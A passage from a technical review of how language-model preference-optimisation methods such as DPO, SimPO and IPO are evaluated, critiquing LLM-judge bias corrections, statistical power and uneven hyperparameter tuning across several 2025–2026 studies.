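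The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs an even better judge than PPI++ does. With unlimited judge verdicts and randomly chosen labels, its variance is (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times that of human labels alone. It therefore improves on human labels alone only when ρ² exceeds 0.5, the point above which PPI++ more than halves the variance. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving Alpaca-13B, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval answers from GPT-4, probably because those comparisons were easier.

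A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose a model wins 90% of its comparisons and a judge calls 90% of them wins at random. The judge agrees with people 82% of the time and reports the correct win rate on average, but its verdicts contain no information about individual answers. Dorner and colleagues also show that agreement alone is weak evidence that a judge ranks models correctly. In the worst case, a judge would need 99% agreement with people on each of two models 2 points apart to guarantee the right order.

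There are several replies to the theorem, some from Dorner and colleagues themselves. Halving the cost of expert labels is a substantial saving. Some tasks are easier to judge than to perform, so a weaker model can still be a good judge. Researchers can also choose which answers to label instead of sampling them at random. Dorner and colleagues tried dividing the prompts into groups, but for the strongest models, using the judge still rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends PPI to rankings in which earlier votes determine which pair of models people compare next.

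Detecting small gaps still takes many human labels, even with the full saving. If two models each win about half the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point lead with 80% power takes about 2,180 prompts on which people have judged both models' answers. The full saving halves that to 1,090, which is still more prompts than AlpacaEval 2 contains.

### Tests and limits on the judge's error rates

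Researchers can correct the threshold that a judge's score has to pass instead of correcting the score itself. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) do this in *Noisy but Valid* to certify that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They calculate the failure rate that the judge would be expected to give a model exactly at the limit, then allow a margin for uncertainty in both the judge's score and its estimated error rates.

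The same method can test whether model B beats the baseline more than half the time. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a model that truly wins 50% of the time would score 65%. On 605 prompts, B would need 68.2% for a significant result at the 5% level if the error rates were known exactly, and 70.7% if they were estimated from 100 wins and 100 losses. In an ordinary test against 50%, a score of 65% would be highly significant even if B were no better than the baseline.

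Feng and colleagues tested the method on small models that classify toxic comments and hate speech, and on Alpaca-7B's answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset about unsafe answers. Llama models were the judges. The rate of false certifications stayed near the intended 5%. With accurate judges, the test certified safe models more often than a test based on human labels alone, but with poor judges it could certify them less often. Tests based on PPI usually had more power than this method. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because their method shows what kinds of errors the judge makes. They also warn against choosing a judge with the same labels used for the final test, unless the test corrects for having tried several judges.

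A test using the judge's exact error rates would have been more powerful than any of these, and they call this difference the oracle gap. For model A, adding 20,000 judge verdicts to 200 human labels would cut the standard error to 0.7 points if the error rates were known, but only to 3.1 if they had to be estimated from the same labels. Knowing the error rates would therefore remove the factor-of-two limit, but taking them from another model's answers would bring back the false gap between A and B.

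Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to recover part of this gain. Their method finds the failure rate and judge error rates that best fit all the human and judge labels, but limits the error rates to a plausible range. For example, if people find 20 failures and the judge catches 16 of them, the method restricts the judge's detection rate to between about 67% and 87%, the middle 75% of the Bayesian posterior for that rate. This restriction reduces variance, but introduces bias if the judge's true error rate lies outside the range.

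On toxic comments and SafeRLHF, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 23% on toxic comments and 30% on SafeRLHF. The gains were largest when there were few human labels. A 9% reduction has the same effect as adding about 10% more labels, and a 30% reduction the same effect as adding about 43% more.

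The ranges come from the same human labels as the rest of the estimate, and Shen and colleagues' theory does not cover this reuse. Their experiments also measured the failure rate of one model at a time. A small bias could matter more in a comparison of two DPO variants if it differed between them.

### Whose verdict counts as true

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people often disagree. Lee and colleagues assume that a fixed procedure settles disagreements, though different procedures can produce different winners. Feng and colleagues leave the problem to future work.

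Suppose 55% of people prefer model B's answer on 60 of 100 prompts, and 90% prefer model A's on the other 40. By majority vote, B wins 60 prompts to 40, but averaged over all prompts, only 37% of people prefer B. The two methods disagree because majority voting ignores the size of each majority, while averaging lets large majorities on fewer prompts outweigh slight majorities on more.

A small panel measures neither quantity exactly. If 60% of people prefer an answer, a majority of three random raters will choose it 65% of the time, and larger panels will choose it more often. The "true" win rate therefore depends on the size of the panel, so a paper should report the panel size and the rule for combining votes.

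If the target is the average preference, one randomly chosen rater per prompt gives an unbiased estimate, and disagreement between raters only adds noise. For a fixed number of labels, labelling more prompts is better than asking several people about the same one, for the same reason that new prompts are better than repeated answers.

Disagreement between raters also limits how much a judge can help. Suppose two raters agree on two thirds of comparisons, about the rate for Awuni and colleagues' raters, and the model wins half the time. Even a judge that gave the exact share of people who prefer each answer could not reliably predict individual labels, because they depend on which rater does the labelling. The highest possible ρ² is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 1/3, so each human label combined with the judge's scores is at most as informative as 1.5 human labels alone. For it to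 be as informative as two, raters would have to agree at least 75% of the time.

Researchers who care about factual accuracy may prefer expert verdicts to the average preference. By that standard, crowd workers are imperfect judges too, and Dorner and colleagues point out that the same corrections and limits apply to them. If raters favour a confident style over accuracy, correcting a judge towards their labels will reproduce that preference. Collecting more labels from the same raters will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the preference.

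## Which gains survive controlled comparison

The group that proposed SimPO produced the SimPO results and also tuned the eight rival losses. Three larger studies did not propose a new loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned eight losses on a common pipeline. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained DPO and 19 variants five times each (this Li worked on neither Arena-Hard nor the preference-leakage study). Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared DPO and some of its relatives with reinforcement learning. The studies' results for individual methods conflict, largely because the researchers tuned the methods differently and measured different things.

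### Eight losses on one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the UltraChat dataset, then trained each resulting model on the same UltraFeedback pairs with each loss. ORPO and a related loss, ASFT, normally combine fine-tuning and preference learning in a single stage. To make them comparable with the other losses, the group moved fine-tuning into a separate stage and added a β parameter, which the original versions lack. In a preliminary experiment on the 8B model, the separate stage alone raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, while DPO scored 23.4%. Comparing DPO with the original ORPO would therefore have shown a gap of almost nine points that came from the pipeline.

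The group tried at least six values of β for every loss, usually with four learning rates, and used about 651 GPU-days in total. The search was not perfectly equal, because on the 8B model they tried only one learning rate for SimPO but three for DPO and IPO.

Four of the losses are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise, and separately raise the preferred answer's score and lower the other answer's score. The table shows win rates in per cent. The "top three" column averages each method's three best settings.

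| Loss | Type | 3B, length-controlled | 8B, length-controlled | 8B, top three | 8B, Arena-Hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 19.0 (17.1–20.8) |
| IPO | pairwise | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 19.1 (17.5–20.6) |
| SimPO | pairwise | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 21.5 (19.6–23.4) |
| ORPO | pairwise | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 20.9 (18.9–22.9) |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 17.3 (15.5–19.1) |
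| NCA | pointwise | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 15.1 (13.6–16.7) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 15.2 (13.7–16.8) |
| ASFT | pointwise | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 13.5 (11.9–15.0) |

On the 3B model, all eight losses are within 1.1 points of each other on length-controlled win rate. On the 8B model, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one, and the same holds on Mistral. Selection bias from tuning doesn't explain this, because NCA, a pointwise loss, was tuned over 36 settings, and SimPO, a pairwise one, over only seven.

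The four pairwise losses are hard to tell apart on the 8B model's length-controlled win rate. ORPO has the highest score, but falls to last of the four when its three best settings are averaged. The differences on Arena-Hard are clearer than the paper's title suggests. SimPO leads DPO there by 2.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.06 in an unpaired test, which would fall to about 0.01 in a paired test if the scores have a correlation of 0.5. On Mistral, SimPO beats IPO on Arena-Hard (22.3% to 15.9%, with intervals that don't overlap) but trails it on the length-controlled win rate (23.1% to 24.5%). SimPO also has a higher raw win rate than IPO on AlpacaEval 2, so longer answers may explain part of its Arena-Hard lead.

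The errors printed beside the length-controlled scores are not usable. For IPO on Mistral, the paper gives an error of 0.06 points, whereas the error on the raw win rate is 1.29. 805 prompts are too few to measure a win rate to within 0.06 points. The small figure probably reflects only the spread of the regression's predictions.

### The permutation test over 70 groupings

To test whether pairwise losses are better as a group, Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test with the eight losses as its units. If the labels "pairwise" and "pointwise" meant nothing, any four of the eight losses could equally well have carried the first label. There are

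$$\binom{8}{4} = \frac{8 \times 7 \times 6 \times 5}{4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 70$$

ways to choose four. The test calculates the gap between the group averages for each choice, and the p-value is the share of choices with a gap at least as large as the real one.

On the 8B model, the four pairwise losses have the four highest scores, so none of the other 69 groupings gives as large a gap. The p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, which is the smallest possible because the real grouping always counts as one of the 70. On the 3B model, the length-controlled gap is only 0.5 points and three other groupings give a gap at least as large, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057. The raw win rate and Arena-Hard also give p-values of 0.014 on the 3B model, but MT-Bench gives 0.44.

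A p-value of 0.014 indicates that the groups separate completely, but it does not measure the gap between them. It would be the same if the pairwise losses had led by a tenth of a point. The test is also one-sided, and a two-sided version could not give a p-value below 0.029. Even the one-sided test could not reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for the four benchmark scores, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125.

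Results on other models and tasks are better evidence than the p-value. The group trained Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems and scored them by correct answers, without a judge. The scores for pairwise and pointwise losses overlapped at 7 billion parameters but separated completely at 14 billion. These experiments reuse the same eight losses, so they provide little evidence on whether other pairwise losses would do well. In a tighter test, the group built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two further scoring formulas. The pairwise version scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points on the 7B model and by 0.9 and 2.4 points on the 14B model.

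Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest a reason. If a model scores the preferred answer 3 and the other 1, a DPO-style pairwise loss is −log σ(3 − 1), or 0.13. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, that loss stays the same. ASFT's pointwise loss, which starts at −log σ(3) − log σ(−1), or 1.36, falls to 0.63, although the ranking of the answers has not improved. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to shift the average score for each prompt. In simulations with tiny neural networks, this hurt only networks of intermediate size, because the smallest could not learn the shift and the largest had capacity to spare.

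The explanation fits the results, but it is flexible enough to account for ties too. One can attribute the tie between the two types on the 3B model to the task being too hard for the model, and the near-tie in summarising Reddit posts to the task being too easy.

### Twenty losses with five runs each

Li's study covers about 240 training runs in oxRL, a software framework in which methods share all their code except the loss. Li trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on preference pairs made from GSM8K's training problems. The main score was the share of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems that a model answered correctly in the required format. This score avoids a judge's biases, but it measures accuracy on one kind of maths problem rather than which answers people prefer. In the SimPO paper, methods that raised win rates often lowered GSM8K accuracy, so methods may rank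 differently on the two measures.

The largest experiment trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 variants, using five seeds for each. These are some of the results.

| Loss | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
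| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

With 19 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0026. Only SimPO differs significantly from DPO at that threshold, and it performs worse. Li concludes that practitioners should use plain DPO because none of the variants improves on it.

The data don't establish that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point, as Li's summary puts it. The 95% interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so the gain could be much larger. The results don't establish that ORPO is better either, because its gain passes the ordinary significance threshold but fails the corrected one, and isn't significant even under the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

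With five runs per method and a significance threshold of 0.05, 80% power requires a true difference of about 2.0 standard deviations. Li states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a gain of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations, but the power at 0.8 standard deviations is about 20%. DPO's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 4.6 points, or nearly 8 points at the corrected threshold. Detecting a 1-point gain with 80% power would take about 80 runs per method, even without the correction.

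SimPO probably did poorly because its β was too low. Li describes the hyperparameters as each method's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and a margin γ of 0.5. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, which is 20 to 25 times as large. SimPO's loss compares γ with β times the gap in average log-probability per token, so the gap has to reach γ/β before the preferred answer leads by the full margin. Meng and colleagues' settings for their Llama-3 base model require a gap of 0.5, which makes a token of the preferred answer on average about 1.6 times as probable as a token of the other. Li's settings require a gap of 5, a factor of about 150. No ordinary pair of answers could reach that, so the loss keeps pushing the gap wider on every pair. On maths problems with larger Qwen 2.5 models, Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with a β of 20, the highest value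 they tried.

The only significant result among the 19 comparisons therefore concerns a setting that the SimPO paper advises against. Li tuned neither the variants nor DPO, so other methods may also have been run at poor settings. Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO's best learning rate changes with model size and that good settings for one dataset don't carry over to another. Li argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion, but in Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, tuning β instead of fixing it at 1 added 8.3 points to ASFT's length-controlled win rate and 3.5 to ORPO's.

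### The fault that made different seeds identical

Li discovered after the first experiments that changing the seed had no effect. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which sets the order of the training examples, uses a seed of 0 unless the programmer supplies another, and oxRL did not pass it the training seed. Every run of a method therefore saw the same examples in the same order and produced the same model. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds, which a reader could have mistaken for perfect stability.

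Li repaired the code and retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1% and SimPO's fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, but the ranking of the five methods stayed the same. KTO's three runs ranged from 48.9% to 53.2%. On the 3B model, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li gives their standard deviation as 2.0, half the gap between them, but the usual sample formula gives 2.8.

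In the repaired runs, IPO beat DPO by 3.2 points, and a test on the six published scores gives a p-value of about 0.01. IPO had also led by 2.6 points in the larger experiment, which found no significant difference. The similar leads suggest that IPO may be better than DPO at these settings, and that the larger experiment was too small to show it.

In the experiment with 20 losses, Li reports that 12 ended training with exactly the same loss value across all five seeds, apparently because of the same fault. Yet the accuracy of all 20 varies between seeds, even though identical models that always output the most probable token should get identical scores. Li does not explain the difference, so it is unclear what the standard deviations for those 12 losses measure, and the p-values depend on those standard deviations.

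### The reversal between 1.5B and 7B

Li found that the ranking of methods at 1.5 billion parameters is almost reversed at 7 billion. The main scores use strict matching, which accepts an answer only in the required format, whereas flexible matching accepts the number anywhere in the text. In this table, "fine-tuning" means further supervised training on correct solutions.

| Method | 1.5B, strict (%) | 7B, strict (%) | 7B, flexible (%) |
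|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

With strict matching, the Spearman correlation between the method rankings at the two model sizes is −0.9, and SimPO rises from last place to first at 7B. With flexible matching at 7B, SimPO is fourth of five and the correlation is −0.3. Most of SimPO's rise is therefore due to answer format, as Li partly acknowledges. Fine-tuning falls from first to last under both matching rules.

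The 7B models used LoRA, while the 1.5B models had all their weights trained. Li found little difference between the two techniques at 3B, so LoRA is probably not the cause. A greater weakness is that each method has in effect only one run at 7B, because Li did not repeat those experiments after repairing the seeds. SimPO leads DPO by 2 points in strict matching, which is about two standard errors, but that standard error covers only the choice of questions and not variation between runs.

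### DPO against reinforcement learning

An older dispute is whether DPO performs as well as the reinforcement learning it was meant to replace. That reinforcement learning usually uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. According to Spangher and colleagues, PPO scored slightly higher than DPO on several benchmarks in experiments from the Tulu project, a series of openly documented training recipes. The choice of data also mattered. Among the 14 preference datasets compared in the same line of work, synthetic pairs with separate ratings for different aspects of an answer worked best. *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), instead argued for REINFORCE, a much simpler algorithm, over both PPO and DPO. Spangher and colleagues consider the tuning in all these studies limited.

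Their own study used more than 3,500 training runs on models with 2 billion parameters. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully and harmlessly. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as 17, but the table of win rates lists 18. Each algorithm had a grid of 27 settings, from three values for each of three hyperparameters. A 7B model compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts.

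| Method | Win rate on summaries (%) | Win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. REINFORCE with baseline similarly subtracts an expected reward from each answer's reward.

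The paper gives no intervals. With 200 prompts, a win rate of 69% has a 95% interval of about ±6 points, so the top three methods are indistinguishable on helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO's leads of 10 and 11 points over PPO would each be significant as a single planned test, but 18 methods form 153 pairs, and some leads that large could arise by chance among so many comparisons. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that the judge is right only 70% of the time. If it is equally accurate on wins and losses, a model that beat the SFT model on every prompt would score 70%, so methods that score near 70% could differ a good deal in quality.

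This study also used an unusual version of DPO, which collected new preferences during training instead of learning from a fixed set of pairs. This gave it one of reinforcement learning's main advantages, so its success against PPO does not contradict the Tulu result.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Methods and model sizes | Measure | Tuning | Runs per setting | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
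| Meng and colleagues | 9 losses, 7B and 8B | Judged win rate | Up to 12 settings for DPO, 48 for SimPO | 1 | SimPO usually best |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 8 losses, 3B to 14B | Judged win rate, maths | At least 6 values of β | 1 | Pairwise beats pointwise on larger models |
| Li | 20 losses at 1.5B, fewer up to 7B | Maths accuracy | None for the 20 losses | 5 at 1.5B, fewer elsewhere | No variant significantly better than DPO |
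| Spangher and colleagues | 17 algorithms, 2B | Judged win rate, 200 prompts | 27 settings each | Not stated | DPO, GRPO and REINFORCE with baseline near the top |

IPO's results can depend heavily on the search range. Meng and colleagues found it 3.3 to 6.5 points behind DPO on the length-controlled win rate in all four of their settings, but Gorbatovski and colleagues found it 1.4 points ahead on Llama 3.1 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues' best β for IPO was 0.001 on all three chat models, while the smallest value that Meng and colleagues tried was 0.01. IPO steers the gap between the two log-ratios towards 1/(2β), so the best target was 500, while the largest that Meng and colleagues tried was 50.

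The same may apply to DPO. Its best β on the 8B model was 0.003, and Meng and colleagues again tried nothing below 0.01. In their Llama-3 base setting, SimPO led DPO by 3.8 points on the length-controlled win rate and by 7.5 on Arena-Hard. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' similar setting, the leads were 0.8 and 2.5. Better tuning of DPO plausibly explains much of the difference, although the two experiments also used different versions of Llama and different SFT models.

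Choosing settings by the wrong measure can have a similar effect. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings with the lowest validation loss were only weakly related to those that did best on benchmarks. A group that tunes DPO by its loss and a new method by win rate will probably underrate DPO.

### Loss, data and model size

Li ranks design decisions by their effect on GSM8K accuracy, with about 50 points for model size, 10 for the training paradigm, 9 for using reinforcement learning instead of fixed preference pairs, and 1 for the loss function. The 7B model already scored 56 points more than the 0.5B model before any training with these methods, so the 50 points are not a gain from that training. The 1 point for the loss function is too low, because ORPO led DPO by 4.1 points in Li's own results.

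Li also found that differences between methods nearly vanish outside the training task. Five methods on the 1.5B model spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but 0.5 on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. About half of the GSM8K range came from running SimPO at its unsuitable β. The MATH range is smaller than the standard error of a single score, so the different ranking Li reports there is meaningless.

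Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments permit a similar comparison for length-controlled win rates.

| Change | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Best instead of worst pairwise loss, 8B | 1.4 |
| Average pairwise instead of average pointwise loss, 8B | 5.1 |
| Separate fine-tuning stage for ORPO, 8B | 9.3 |
| DPO instead of no preference optimisation, 3B | 6.4 |
| DPO instead of no preference optimisation, 8B | 16.6 |
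| 8B instead of 3B model, both with DPO | 15.4 |

Preference optimisation itself made a large difference, and the larger model gained more from the same pairs. Data can matter as much as model size. Melikidze and colleagues found a 30-point spread between the ways of selecting answer pairs that they compared. Each of these figures depends on how different the options were, so none is a fixed property of "loss" or "data". Including a badly flawed loss, for example, would make the choice of loss look far more important.

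### The case for new losses

People who develop new losses can answer that a null result from untuned methods doesn't show how well those methods perform when tuned. They can also cite experiments that remove one part of a loss at a time. In the Mistral base setting, SimPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 16.8% without the margin, and to 11.9% without length normalisation, below DPO's 15.1%. When GPT-4.1 re-evaluated the Llama-3 checkpoints, SimPO's lead over DPO on the original Arena-Hard prompts shrank but did not disappear.

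A loss can also be useful without raising the win rate. Because SimPO needs no second copy of the model, it cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues note that a more careful DPO implementation could match the memory saving.

Several newer papers report gains over tuned baselines. *AdaDPO* (2026) tuned its own loss and DPO over the same 16 combinations of learning rate and β. AdaDPO had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, at 48.3%. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 42.9% and AdaDPO 41.5%, with overlapping intervals. The equal tuning makes the AlpacaEval 2 lead more credible, but the lead did not extend to Arena-Hard.

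*$\xi$-DPO* (2026) presents ease of tuning as an advantage, and reports the best or nearly the best AlpacaEval 2 scores without an extensive search. On one Mistral model, its win rate was 12% higher in relative terms than that of AlphaDPO, a recent rival, which would be a gain of 3.6 points if AlphaDPO's win rate were 30%. A loss that works well at its first setting would save developers money even if a fully tuned DPO matched it, but showing this requires scores at several tuning budgets.

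Some improvements add to existing losses instead of replacing them. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that one such addition, MaPPO, improved DPO and four variants, apart from small drops on MT-Bench, and needed no new hyperparameters. MaPPO adjusts the loss using reward scores, so part of the gain may come from the extra information those scores provide about the answers.

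*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) handles selection more carefully. It chose settings and checkpoints for DPO and PPO by win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts and did not use AlpacaEval scores for tuning. Its modified PPO improved on the baseline for Pythia-2.8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3-8B, and so did several alternative schedules that the tuning had not selected. A gain that appears across models and neighbouring settings is unlikely to come from one lucky checkpoint. But the modification applies to reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that another DPO loss would produce a similar gain.
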